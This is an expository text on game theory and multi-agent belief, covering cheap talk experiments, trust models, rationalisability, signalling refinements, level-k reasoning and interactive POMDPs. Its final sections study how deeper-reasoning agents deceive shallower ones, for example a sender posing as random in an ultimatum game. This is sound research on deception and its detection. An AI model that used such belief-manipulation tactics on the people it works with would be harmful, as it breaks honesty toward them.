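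*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* describes the same pattern across 25 years of experiments. According to the paper, senders tend to exaggerate by adding something to the true number, so receivers can infer more than they could in equilibrium. If every sender adds 2, a receiver who notices can subtract 2 and learn the exact number. Lafky, Lai and Lim discuss one possible explanation, that people reason only a limited number of steps from a starting assumption of honesty. In models of this kind, the least sophisticated senders typically tell the truth, and each further step of reasoning removes only part of the effect of that honesty.

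People do worse at interpreting silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the number, and senders earned more the higher the guess. Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. For example, if receivers guess 2.5 when they hear nothing, senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by staying silent, and the receivers' guesses are too high by 1 on average.

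Jin and colleagues also asked senders and receivers what they believed. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and their predictions were closely related to how much they withheld. Senders who withheld low numbers were therefore exploiting a weakness they had anticipated.

Frechette (2017) presented an experiment that combined commitment with verifiable and unverifiable messages. Senders learned to exploit the ability to commit to a reporting rule, and receivers learned how to respond. Commitment increased the information that reached receivers when messages were unverifiable and decreased it when they were verifiable. The trading game shows why. The buyer learns nothing useful from cheap talk, so a promise to admit to 4/7 of bad items is an improvement. With certificates, unravelling would have revealed everything to the buyer, and a seller who can commit prefers to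 reveal less. However, senders revealed more than the theory predicts when messages were verifiable and less when they were not.

### Agents that keep a record of trust

Designers of artificial agents must give them a way to decide which messages to believe. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee made an early proposal in *Toward a Theory of Honesty and Trust Among Communicating Autonomous Agents* (1993). Their agents allow for the possibility that a message is false or will not be believed. A sender works out how a message would change the receiver's choice and sends it if the change would raise the sender's own expected payoff. A receiver can model this calculation to judge whether the sender had a reason to lie.

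*Honesty, Trust, and Rational Communication in Multiagent Semi-Competitive Environments* (Lam, 2004) describes a game that shows the limits of this reasoning. Three agents compete for several goals. Pursuing a goal has a cost, and if two agents pursue the same one, a fixed order of priority decides who gets it. Agent 2 is about to pursue a goal worth 10, at a cost of 4, because it does not know about another goal worth 20 that it could reach at a cost of 2. Agent 1 also wants the first goal but has lower priority for it, so it gains by telling agent 2 about the second. Agent 3 wants the second goal, for which agent 2 would also have priority, so it gains by keeping quiet.

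If agent 2 hears about the second goal from agent 1, it can infer that agent 1 wants agent 2 out of the way. But agent 1 would have the same motive to invent the goal if it did not exist, so agent 2 cannot tell from the motive whether the message is true. Agent 2 should go to the second goal if it gives the message a probability above 0.4, since the expected payoff is then more than the 6 it would get from the first goal. It must base that probability on something other than agent 1's incentives.

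Trust models are meant to help an agent decide how far to trust another. Lam recounts that Marsh related trust to the risk and importance of the matter and to the other agent's competence, while Mui and colleagues defined it as the probability that an agent will cooperate next time, given its past behaviour. In Lam's own model, the receiver calculates how persuasive a message is from its impression of the sender, the sender's reputation, its own attitude to risk and the payoff that believing the message would bring. It believes the message if the result exceeds a threshold that Lam calls stubbornness. Senders decide whether to lie in a similar way, by comparing the temptation with their own sincerity.

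A receiver that learns becomes more stubborn and less willing to take risks after someone cheats it. It becomes less stubborn if it has believed many true messages, or has believed nobody for a long time. In Lam's simulations, these agents did much better than agents using existing models, which used either trustworthiness or payoff but not both.

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee assume that the sender calculates its advantage, and that the receiver knows enough about the sender's payoffs to repeat the calculation. A receiver that uses a trust score instead treats honesty as a habit and infers it from the sender's record. The record is useful for judging senders who are honest or dishonest by nature, but a strategic sender can shape its record.

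Suppose the buyer in the trading game learns the quality of each item after buying it, and sets h to the share of a seller's past bad items that the seller admitted were bad. A seller with a long record can keep this share at 4/7 by lying about 3/7 of its bad items. It then makes a sale in 60% of encounters, as it would if it could commit to a rule, and the buyer breaks even.

The buyer does worse if the stakes vary and its score for the seller ignores them. Suppose one item in ten is large, with gains and losses of 20 instead of 1. A seller who is honest about every small item and calls every large one good admits to 90% of its bad items. So when the seller calls a large item good, the buyer gives that a probability of 0.81 and buys the item. Over ten encounters, the buyer on average gains 2.7 from the nine small items and loses 8 on the large one. If the buyer had weighted each past report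 by the money at stake, the seller's score would have been 9/29, or about 0.31, and the buyer would have declined the large item.

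## Believing that opponents are rational, before and after a surprise

Weighing a message by its sender's motives makes sense only if the sender acts on those motives, so the receiver has to believe that the sender is rational. Game theorists often assume common belief in rationality, which means that everyone believes everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on without end. Common knowledge has the same structure, with knowledge in place of belief.

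### Deleting actions that no belief supports

In the following game, each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 1 |
| Middle | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 5, 1 |

Common belief in rationality removes two of the six actions:

1. Right earns Column 1 whatever Row does. A coin toss between Left and Centre would earn Column at least 2 on average whatever Row does. So whatever Column believes about Row, either Left or Centre is better than Right, and a rational Column never plays Right.
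2. If Row believes that Column is rational, Row gives Right probability 0. Bottom is then worth 1, and a coin toss between Top and Middle would earn 2, so Row does not play Bottom.
3. The other four actions survive. Top is the best reply to Left, Left to Middle, Middle to Centre, and Centre to Top, so each is rational under some belief that the earlier steps allow.

Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently proposed this kind of reasoning in 1984. The surviving actions are called rationalisable. Brandenburger and Dekel showed that common belief in rationality allows exactly these actions. Tan and Werlang obtained the same result, as Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2017) recall in *Reasoning about rationality*.

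The rule protects Row from a rival who pretends to be careless. Suppose Column plays Right a few times and convinces Row that it often does so by accident. If Row thinks Left and Centre are otherwise equally likely, Bottom becomes its best action once the probability of Right exceeds 1/6. Column then stops playing Right and gets 3 per round, while Row gets 1. If Row had kept believing that Column was rational and mixed evenly between Top and Middle, each would have averaged 2. But if Column really is careless and always plays Right, Row earns nothing by keeping that belief and playing Top or Middle, while Bottom would earn it 5 per round.

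Repeated deletion can also lead to predictions that few people would expect to come true. In the traveller's dilemma, which Bjorndahl and colleagues discuss, an airline has damaged two passengers' luggage, and each passenger claims a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, but adds 2 for whoever claimed less and subtracts 2 for whoever claimed more. Claiming 100 is never a best response, since 99 does better if the other passenger claims 99 or 100 and no worse otherwise. The same argument then removes 99, and after 98 rounds only a claim of 2 is left. People in experiments typically claim much more than 2.

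Bjorndahl and colleagues suggest keeping the structure of the rule but letting players do something other than maximise expected payoff. One alternative is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the difference between what a player gets and the most it could have got against the same choice by the opponent. Suppose a passenger thinks the other will claim either 96 or 100. Claiming 100 has a maximum regret of 3, because it earns 94 against a claim of 96, when claiming 95 would have earned 97. No other claim has a smaller maximum regret, so 100 is a reasonable choice for this passenger. Allowing more decision rules can only weaken the predictions, because every action permitted under fewer rules is still permitted.

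### The rule in logical form

Bjorndahl and colleagues also state belief in rationality as a set of axioms. They start from the logic of consistent, introspective belief described earlier and add a symbol RAT for "is rational". Their first axioms are that each player takes exactly one action, is sure which action it is taking, and is sure whether it is rational.

The main axiom links rationality to what a player considers possible. For each action, one can list the sets of opponents' actions over which some probabilities would make it a best response. A rational player who takes the action must consider possible all the members of one of these sets, and nothing else. Every set on Bottom's list includes Right, so

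play_Row(Bottom) ∧ RAT_Row → ¬B_Row ¬play_Column(Right).

If Row is rational and plays Bottom, it does not believe that Column will avoid Right. A matching axiom covers players who are not rational. The list for Right is empty, so Column cannot be rational if it plays Right. If Row believes that Column is rational, it must therefore believe that Column will avoid Right, so if Row is also rational, it does not play Bottom.

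The only probability in these axioms is zero, but Bjorndahl and colleagues prove that they yield every truth about rationality that this language can express. The axioms also work for other decision rules, such as minimising regret, once the lists are revised.

In this model, Row can wrongly believe that Column is rational, and a deceiver can exploit that belief. But no player can be wrong about its own rationality, so if all the players believe that everyone is rational, they are all in fact rational.

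### What it takes to reach Nash equilibrium

Even with common belief in rationality, Row can play Top expecting Left while Column plays Centre. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) work out what more the players must know to reach an equilibrium. They use "know" to mean "give probability 1 to", which is belief in the sense used here. They call the probabilities a player gives to the others' actions its conjecture.

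If each player is rational and knows its own payoffs and the others' actions, the players' actions form a Nash equilibrium, because each action is a best reply to the rest. When players are unsure of one another's actions, the equilibrium is in their conjectures about those actions. Two players' conjectures form an equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, each other's rationality and each other's conjectures. Neither has to know that the other knows these things.

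The three-by-three game illustrates why. Suppose Row gives Left probability 2/3 and Centre 1/3, and that both players know everything the theorem requires:

1. Column knows Row's conjecture and payoffs, so it knows that Row will play Top, which is worth 8/3 to Row.
2. Column's conjecture is therefore that Row will play Top for certain, and its best reply is Centre.
3. Row knows this conjecture too, and knows that Column is rational, so it must be certain of Centre. But it was supposed to give Left probability 2/3.

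The contradiction disappears only at the equilibrium probabilities, where Row thinks Left and Centre are equally likely and Column thinks Top and Middle are equally likely.

With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger need stronger conditions, namely that the players have a common prior and that their conjectures are common knowledge. Payoffs and rationality must be known to everyone but need not be common knowledge. One reason is that two players might disagree about a third, but agreement is not enough either. In one of their examples, Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails. Rowena wins if the coins match, and Colin wins if they differ. A third player, Matt, chooses between a sure 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match.

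Everyone thinks that Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to show heads or tails. But Matt also thinks that their choices are correlated and will match three times in four, so the bet is worth 2.25 to him and he takes it. In the only equilibrium, the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the sure 2. In this example, the conjectures, the payoffs and everyone's rationality are common knowledge, but there is no common prior. Matt also takes the bet in another version, where there is a common prior and everyone knows everyone's conjectures, but the conjectures are not common knowledge.

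Aumann and Brandenburger admit that knowing what others think is a strong assumption. They suggest that it might hold for a car buyer who has seen the statistics on customers' bargaining that a salesman relies on. The salesman would probably have preferred to keep that advantage. Rivals usually try to hide their expectations, so a theorist has less reason to expect equilibrium between rivals than between players who have nothing to hide from each other. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and players can also reach an equilibrium by accident.

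### Do people act on their own beliefs?

All these results assume that players choose the best action given their beliefs. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, tested this with 14 two-player games, each with three actions per player. Participants chose actions and stated how likely they thought each of their opponent's actions was. According to Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, participants chose the best response to their own stated beliefs 52% of the time, or 59% when they stated the beliefs first. Choosing at random would have produced the best response about a third of the time. Participants' stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions did.

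In their 2004 working paper, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker tested whether careless errors could explain the mismatch between people's actions and their stated beliefs. They fitted a statistical model that allowed for noise in both, and still rejected the hypothesis that the two were consistent. Other experiments that Wolff and Folli list found consistency rates between 56% and 89%, with the highest in games with two actions per player, where guessing would give 50%.

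These figures do not show how often people play actions like Right, which no belief supports. An action that is wrong for the belief someone stated may be right for another belief they held a moment earlier. Wolff and Folli propose roughly this. In their model, a person has a range of possible estimates and draws one at random each time they make a decision or answer a question. Someone might accept a bet on a football team thinking its chance of winning is 60%, then put it at 33% on the way home despite learning nothing new.

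Wolff and Folli devised the model to explain an experiment in which 55 people chose repeatedly among four boxes. The prize was €7 for picking a different box from the one chosen by a randomly selected participant in an earlier study. Before choosing, people saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier participants' choices. They acted on their stated beliefs about 68% of the time, and more information made no difference overall. Wolff and Folli suggest that information makes people more certain when it agrees with what they already thought, and less certain when it does not. To test the model, they ran a second experiment in which they asked people for their beliefs twice, seven seconds apart, and often got different answers.

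A rival can therefore know what a person said they believed a minute ago and still be quite unsure what that person will do. This weakens the case for being certain that an opponent is rational, at least if the opponent is human. A player who allows that an opponent may err will also cope more easily with surprises.

### Beliefs after an unexpected move

In games with several stages, players see some moves before they choose their own. They can use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs after any move they thought possible. After a move to which they had given probability zero, the numerator and denominator in Bayes' rule are both zero, so the rule doesn't determine what they should believe.

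Perfect Bayesian equilibrium fills this gap as loosely as it can. For a game in which a sender moves and a receiver responds, Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, part of a course at MIT, gives three conditions:

1. Each type of sender chooses the signal that is best for it, given how the receiver responds.
2. After a signal that some type sends, the receiver updates by Bayes' rule and responds as well as it can.
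3. After a signal that no type sends, the receiver's response must still be the best one under some belief about the sender's type.

The last condition excludes threats that would hurt the receiver whatever the sender's type. But a receiver can still "threaten with beliefs", as Kreps and Sobel (1994) put it in *Signalling*. Suppose buyers in the trading game assume that anyone who offers a warranty has a bad item, and sellers know this. If offering a warranty costs anything, no seller will offer one, and buyers will never learn that their assumption is wrong.

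In *Sequential Equilibria* (1982), David Kreps and Robert Wilson tried to restrict what players can believe after a surprise. They imagine that players can make any move by mistake, with at least a tiny probability, so Bayes' rule always applies. A belief is consistent if it is the limit of the beliefs calculated this way as the probability of mistakes shrinks to zero.

In the warranty example, this excludes very little. If good and bad sellers are equally likely to offer a warranty by mistake, the buyer's belief that the item is good stays at 0.3. But if bad sellers slip with probability ε and good ones with probability ε², the belief is

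0.3ε² / (0.3ε² + 0.7ε),

which approaches 0 as ε shrinks. Swapping the two rates makes the belief approach 1, and other choices lead to any value between. Kreps and Sobel note that every belief is automatically consistent in simple signalling games like this one.

Consistency restricts beliefs more when some players lack information. Suppose the seller's assistant has not seen the item but unexpectedly offers a warranty. The assistant's chance of offering one by mistake cannot depend on the item's quality, so the buyer's belief must stay at 0.3. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole made it a separate condition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium that a player cannot signal what it does not know.

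Giacomo Bonanno connects these conditions with the AGM theory of belief revision. He ranks all possible courses of the game by plausibility. An action that a player takes with positive probability leaves the course of play as plausible as before, while an unexpected action makes it less plausible. After a surprise, players believe in the most plausible courses that fit what they have seen, and use Bayes' rule to divide probability among them. The ranking determines what an agent should believe after any move, but as with other plausibility models, the ranking itself must first be specified.

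### Beer and quiche

Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, propose restricting beliefs after an unexpected move by asking who could have gained from it. In their best-known example, a sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. An observer sees the breakfast but not the sender's type, and decides whether to challenge the sender to a duel.

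Cho and Kreps use the payoffs of the war game described earlier, with a duel in place of the attack: 1 for the breakfast that suits the sender's type, beer if strong and quiche if weak, and 2 for avoiding a duel. The observer again gets 1 for a correct decision. The sender's payoffs are:

| | Beer, no duel | Beer, duel | Quiche, no duel | Quiche, duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sender | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
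| Weak sender | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the equilibrium already described for the war game, both types of sender have beer, and the observer would duel only someone who had quiche. A strong sender gets a payoff of 3 and a weak one gets 2.

In another equilibrium, both types have quiche, and the observer would duel only someone who had beer. The observer learns nothing from seeing quiche, so it still thinks the sender is strong with probability 0.9 and does not duel. A weak sender gets 3 and cannot gain by changing. A strong sender gets 2 and would get only 1 by having beer and facing a duel. The observer's threat is rational if it believes that anyone who has beer is weak with probability at least 1/2. Nobody has beer, so this belief does not violate Bayes' rule, and suitable trembles make it consistent.

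The belief is odd all the same, since strong senders are the ones who like beer. Cho and Kreps exclude it with the intuitive criterion, which works as follows:

1. Take an equilibrium and an unexpected signal. Here, everyone has quiche and the signal is beer.
2. Find the types that could not gain from the signal however the observer might reasonably respond. A weak sender already gets 3, and beer would bring it at most 2.
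3. Give these types probability 0. After seeing beer, the observer should be certain that the sender is strong, and so should not duel.
4. Check whether any remaining type would now prefer the signal. A strong sender would get 3 from beer instead of 2 from quiche, so the equilibrium fails.

The equilibrium in which everyone has beer passes the same check. A strong sender gets 3 there and could not gain by switching to quiche, but a weak sender could, so the observer can reasonably take quiche as a sign of weakness.

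Wolitzky describes the idea as an implicit speech in which a sender who has a beer argues that they must be strong, because a weak sender would have no reason to have one. The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected that if players can make such speeches, the game should include the speeches and what others conclude from them. Kreps and Sobel report a related criticism, that the argument takes the equilibrium payoffs for granted while casting doubt on the equilibrium.

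In the breakfast game, a weak sender gets 3 from quiche only if the observer does not duel quiche-eaters. If strong senders all switch to beer, only weak ones still have quiche, and the observer should duel them. A weak sender would then get 1 from quiche and 2 from beer, so it has a reason to switch too, and the observer can no longer take beer as proof of strength. But if everyone has beer, the observer still thinks the sender is strong with probability 0.9, and still does not duel. The criterion therefore selects a sensible outcome here, even though the observer does not remain certain, as the criterion requires, that a beer-drinker is strong.

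The criterion also excludes less when there are more types. In Michael Spence's model of education, more able workers find studying easier and can use it to show employers their ability. With two levels of ability, the criterion selects the equilibrium in which the more able workers study just enough that the others would not copy them. With three, the least able might still gain from extra study if employers took them for the most able, so the criterion cannot always exclude them. Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel proposed a stricter test, which excludes a type if some other type would gain from the signal in every case where the first would be willing to send it.

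Newer approaches avoid imaginary speeches by making the unexpected signal part of the model. According to Wolitzky, Denti assumes that the observer must give up some payoff to see the breakfast. An observer who expects quiche from everyone would not accept that loss to look for beer, so its threat has no effect and strong senders have the breakfast they prefer. As the loss shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches the equilibrium in which everyone has beer. Clark and Fudenberg assume that players start without knowing how others behave, and experiment. Every signal then occurs at some point, and observers can learn from experience who sends it.

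### Looking for a reason

Applying the same idea to longer games gives forward induction, in which a player looks for a reason behind each move that it has seen. Backward induction ignores how the game got to its present stage and asks only what rational players would do from there. Perea (2010), in *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning*, gives a game in which the two lead to opposite choices. Player 1 can stop at once, which gives it 3 and player 2 nothing. If it continues, both choose at the same time:

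| | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| d | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

Player 2 always gets 0 from g, so playing g would be irrational. If player 1 believes that player 2 is rational, it cannot expect more than 2 from continuing, so it stops.

Suppose player 1 continues anyway. With backward induction, player 2 still believes that player 1 expects player 2 to be rational. Player 1 should then choose c, and player 2's best reply is e. With forward induction, player 2 tries to explain why player 1 gave up a certain 3. Player 1 could only do better by playing d and hoping for g, which makes sense if player 1 thought g had a probability above 2/3. Player 2 therefore expects d and plays f.

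Perea treats common belief in future rationality as the basic form of backward induction. Players always believe that the others will choose rationally from now on, and that the others believe this too, but they need not believe that past moves were rational. Forward induction goes back to Pearce's work on games with several stages. In *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (2002), Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi expressed it as a rule about belief.

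An agent strongly believes a claim if it is certain of it at the start and stays certain for as long as what it sees is compatible with the claim. Strong belief in rationality therefore requires an agent to regard an opponent as rational as long as some rational strategy could have produced the opponent's moves. If the moves are also compatible with an opponent who is rational and believes that others are rational, the agent must believe that too, and so on for higher levels. In Perea's game, player 1's decision to continue is compatible with being rational, but not with also believing that player 2 is rational. Player 2 therefore still believes that player 1 is rational, but no longer believes that player 1 considers player 2 rational.

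Looking for the reason behind an opponent's move can help both players. In an example that van Benthem and Klein discuss in *Logics for Analyzing Games*, the first player can take 3 or pass the move to a second player. The second can then take a safe 2, leaving the first with 0, or enter a game in which each gets 4 if both choose the right actions and less otherwise. If the first player passes, it must be aiming for 4, since only that beats the 3 it gave up. A second player who works this out enters the game and gets 4, while one who ignores the reason for the pass takes the safe 2, which leaves both worse off.

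Van Benthem and Klein describe several views of such surprises. Aumann (1995) treats them as errors that imply nothing about future play, while others treat them as signs of the player's beliefs, limits or wish to cooperate. If no belief could justify a player's action, the observer must turn to other hypotheses, including that the player makes mistakes.

Bjorndahl and colleagues add another possibility, that the opponent follows a decision rule other than maximising its expected payoff. They illustrate it with the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. In their version, the first player can stop at the third stage and get 4. If it continues, it gets 2 if the second player stops at the next stage and 7 if not. Stopping is better for the second player, so a first player that maximises its expected payoff would continue only if it thought the second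 might be irrational. But continuing also minimises the first player's largest possible regret, which is 2 if it continues and 3 if it stops. An observer who considers this rule can explain the move without concluding that either player is irrational or thinks the other is.

### Bluffing an observer with one explanation

A bluffer can exploit an observer who always explains surprises the same way. Suppose all senders in the breakfast game normally have beer, and one has quiche. An observer who treats surprises as errors thinks that any type could have ordered the wrong dish, so it still believes that the sender is strong with probability 0.9, and does not duel. A weak sender who knows this can have quiche and get a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

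An observer who looks for a reason concludes that the sender is weak, since only a weak sender could gain from quiche, and starts a duel. Weak senders then go back to beer. But suppose that a few senders are hustlers, strong fighters who enjoy duels and so want to look weak. A hustler gets 1 for having beer, as any strong sender does, but 3 for a duel and nothing for avoiding one. By having quiche, it draws the observer into a duel that the observer would have done better to avoid. The two bluffers get:

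| | Has beer as usual | Quiche, if the observer sees an error | Quiche, if the observer sees a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sender | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hustler | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Each kind of observer can be fooled by only one of the two bluffers. The observer who looks for a reason is right that the hustler is rational but wrong about the hustler's payoffs. Strong belief in rationality makes this mistake worse, because the observer is sure that the move has a reason and knows of only one.

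The observer does better if it gives both explanations some probability. Suppose 10% of senders are weak and 5% are hustlers. In equilibrium, all the hustlers and half the weak senders eat quiche, so a quiche-eater is equally likely to be either. The observer is then indifferent between duelling and not, and duels half the time. A weak sender gets an average of 2 from quiche, the same as from beer, so it no longer gains by pretending to have made a mistake. A hustler still gets 1.5 on average, but only half of what it would get from an observer who always took quiche as a sign of weakness.

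## Reasoners that model others only to a limited depth

The observer in the breakfast game did well by giving some probability to hustlers as well as to weak senders, which it could do only because it had thought of hustlers. A rival's plan may depend on what the rival thinks the observer thinks, and an observer who stops reasoning one level earlier has no hypothesis that describes that plan. Common belief in rationality requires players to reason through every level, but real people and programs stop after a few.

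### Guessing two thirds of the average

In a well-known game, many players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so a guess above 66.7 makes no sense. If everyone realises this, a guess above 44.4 makes no sense either, and repeating the argument leaves only 0.

People guess much higher than 0. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, reported an average first guess of about 36. When the Danish newspaper *Politiken* offered a prize of 5,000 kroner, 19,196 people entered and the average was about 33. The winning guess was therefore about 22, so anyone who reasoned all the way to 0 lost.

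Level-k models explain such guesses by assuming that players reason for a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player ignores the others, and modellers usually assume that it picks a number uniformly at random, so its guess averages 50. A level-1 player guesses 33.3 because it thinks everyone else is at level 0. A level-2 player guesses 22.2 because it thinks everyone else is at level 1. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. Many *Politiken* readers chose 33.3, and a smaller group chose 22.2. Most estimates put people between levels 0 and 3.

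In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model, in which a player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. For example, a player who thinks that half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average guess of 41.7 and guesses 27.8.

The same reasoning can account for the high claims in the traveller's dilemma. If level-0 passengers are equally likely to claim any amount from 2 to 100, a level-1 passenger does best by claiming 96 or 97. Each further level lowers the claim by 1, so a level-3 passenger still claims 94 or 95.

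Someone may guess high because they can't reason further or because they doubt that the others will. The two-player version of the guessing game separates these explanations, because the lower guess always wins and 0 is therefore the safest choice whatever one believes about the other player. Most people still don't choose 0 the first time, so high guesses come at least partly from limits in people's own reasoning. Their guesses fall with repetition, mainly because they see what the other player chose and adapt to it.

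In both models, each player assumes that nobody else reasons as deeply as it does. This mistake does not always benefit the deepest thinker. If everyone else guesses 33.3, a guess of 22.2 wins, but a guess of 0 is further from the target than 33.3 is. A rival needs to know how deeply the others reason and go one step further. In games with many rounds, it can also use its early moves to influence the others' beliefs.

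### Putting the opponent's beliefs into the state

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) gave a general model of limited-depth reasoning for agents that act repeatedly. It extended the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one agent acts in a world whose state it cannot fully see, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The interactive version, or I-POMDP, adds the other agent to the state.

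Let S be the set of physical states. For agent i facing agent j, the interactive states at depth l are

ISᵢ,₀ = S, and ISᵢ,ₗ = S × Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁ for l ≥ 1.

Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁ is the set of models of j that i considers. Most of these models are types in Harsanyi's sense, with j's own beliefs nested to depth l − 1. The rest are subintentional models, such as "j acts at random", which describe j's behavior without giving it any beliefs. Because the nesting stops at depth 0, a computer can in principle carry out the calculations. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) describes finitely nested I-POMDPs as the computable counterparts of general I-POMDPs.

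After each round, agent i updates its probability for each pair of a physical state s and a type θ:

b′(s′, θ′) ∝ Σ b(s, θ) × P(aⱼ | θ) × P(s′ | s, a) × P(oᵢ | s′, a) × P(θ′ | θ, a, s′).

The sum covers the old states, the old types and j's possible actions aⱼ, and a stands for both agents' actions. The factors after b(s, θ) are, in order, the probability that j with type θ would choose aⱼ, that the actions would change the world from s to s′, that i would then observe oᵢ, and that j's beliefs would change to those in θ′. Only the belief part of j's type can change, since its payoffs and abilities stay fixed. Agents cannot see or alter one another's beliefs directly, so i can change what j believes only by changing what j observes.

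The trading game can illustrate the update. Suppose a buyer sees a rival buyer consult the mechanic from the earlier example, who passes 90% of good items and 20% of bad ones. The first buyer does not see the report, but it can work out that the rival's probability for a good item is now 0.66 after a pass or 0.05 after a fail. The first buyer therefore considers four interactive states:

| Item | Rival's probability that the item is good | First buyer's probability for this state |
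|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Good | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Bad | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Bad | 0.05 | 0.56 |

The rival then makes an offer for the item. It would do so only if its probability that the item is good were 0.66, so the first buyer can rule out the second and fourth states. The first buyer's probability then rises to match the rival's, even though the first buyer has never seen the report.

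### Why an agent cannot represent a deeper one

The first buyer reasons at depth 1, because it considers what the rival believes about the item but not what the rival believes about the first buyer. A rival secretly working for the seller could reason at depth 2, predict the first buyer's update, and make an offer just to raise the first buyer's probability to 0.66. If such rivals make an offer for every item, the first buyer buys everything and loses an average of 0.4 per item, as the credulous buyer did.

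The first buyer cannot correct this with more evidence. Its set of models contains only rivals of depth 0, so it gives probability zero to a rival of depth 2, and Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. Adding deeper rivals to the set makes the models circular. A full description of the depth-2 rival includes its beliefs about the first buyer, and therefore the first buyer's own beliefs. If those beliefs covered the depth-2 rival, they would have to contain a complete description of themselves. Models of unlimited mutual reasoning avoid a fixed cut-off, but they need other restrictions to work.

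An agent can sometimes predict a deeper opponent without representing its reasoning. The first buyer could add a subintentional model in which the rival makes an offer for everything, and the buyer would give the rival's offers less weight. But the buyer would have to think of this pattern beforehand, and a rival that knew the buyer's list of models could choose a pattern not on it.

### Four axioms of deception

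Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, study how deeper agents use this advantage and how shallower ones might resist. The ℵ (aleph) marks opponents that lie outside an agent's set of models. The paper numbers depths from −1, which corresponds to level 0 in the guessing game. From depth 0 up, each agent models others as exactly one level shallower than itself.

A policy counts as deceptive if it satisfies four axioms:

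1. Incentive compatibility: the deceiver expects to earn at least as much from this policy as from any other, including honest ones.
2. Epistemic manipulation: for some period, the victim gives a false type at least as much probability as the deceiver's true type. The false belief may also concern what the deceiver thinks, as when an enemy persuades the victim that it regards the victim as a friend.
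3. Behavioural causality: the false belief leads the victim to act in a way that is worse for the victim and better for the deceiver.
4. Cognitive dominance: the deceiver reasons more deeply than the victim, and the victim does not notice the deception.

The third axiom uses regret, the difference between what the victim earns and what it would have earned with enough depth to see through the bluff. The victim cannot calculate this, so Alon and colleagues instead use its actual reward minus the reward its beliefs led it to expect.

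This definition is narrower than the one Ward and colleagues gave. In the war game, a weak signaller deceives by defending, but the target already understands the signaller's policy and would not choose better by reasoning more deeply. The last two axioms therefore exclude that case. They restrict the definition to deception that exploits a gap in reasoning, which makes it suitable for studying limited depth but less suitable as a general account of deception.

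### A sender that poses as random

The main experiment uses a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives 1 unit and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they divide the unit as proposed. Otherwise, both get nothing for that round.

The receiver has depth 0 and knows of three possible senders, all of depth −1. One makes offers at random. The other two have thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, and value an accepted offer at 1 minus the offer minus the threshold. Each threshold sender starts with an offer close to 0. A rejected offer becomes the floor for its later offers, and an accepted offer becomes the ceiling.

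The receiver quickly works out which of the three senders it faces. It rejects a threshold sender's low offers to push later ones up, until the sender will go no higher. It accepts whatever a random sender offers, because rejecting an offer would not affect the next one. Alon and colleagues count the strategic rejections as deception too. But a threshold sender has no model of the receiver, so it is hard to say what false belief the sender acquires.

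A sender of depth 1 can simulate all this reasoning. It also has a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, but it exploits the receiver as follows:

1. It opens with a relatively high offer. With the payoffs and the amount of noise used in the simulations, an opening offer of 0.5 is nearly eight times as likely to come from a random sender as from a threshold sender.
2. The receiver concludes that the sender is probably random, and decides to accept everything.
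3. The sender cuts its offers sharply. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with probability 1/11, so no offer is too low to have come from one.
4. The receiver keeps accepting, and in the simulations it still took the sender for a random one at the end of the game.

The deceiver keeps 40% more than the receiver expects if its threshold is 0.1, and 70% more if its threshold is 0.5. It gives up something with its high opening offer but recovers this in later rounds. The trick works whenever the receiver knows of some type, not necessarily a random sender, that it would treat more favourably than the deceiver's true type.

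### Testing whether any known opponent fits

Bayes' rule only compares the types that the receiver knows, so the receiver can't use it to discover that none of them fits the sender. If all of them explain the evidence badly, the least bad one still ends up with most of the probability. The absolute probability of the record doesn't help in this game either, because a random sender produces every sequence of 12 offers with the same probability, about 1 in 3 trillion, whether the sequence is twelve offers of 0.1 or a thorough mixture.

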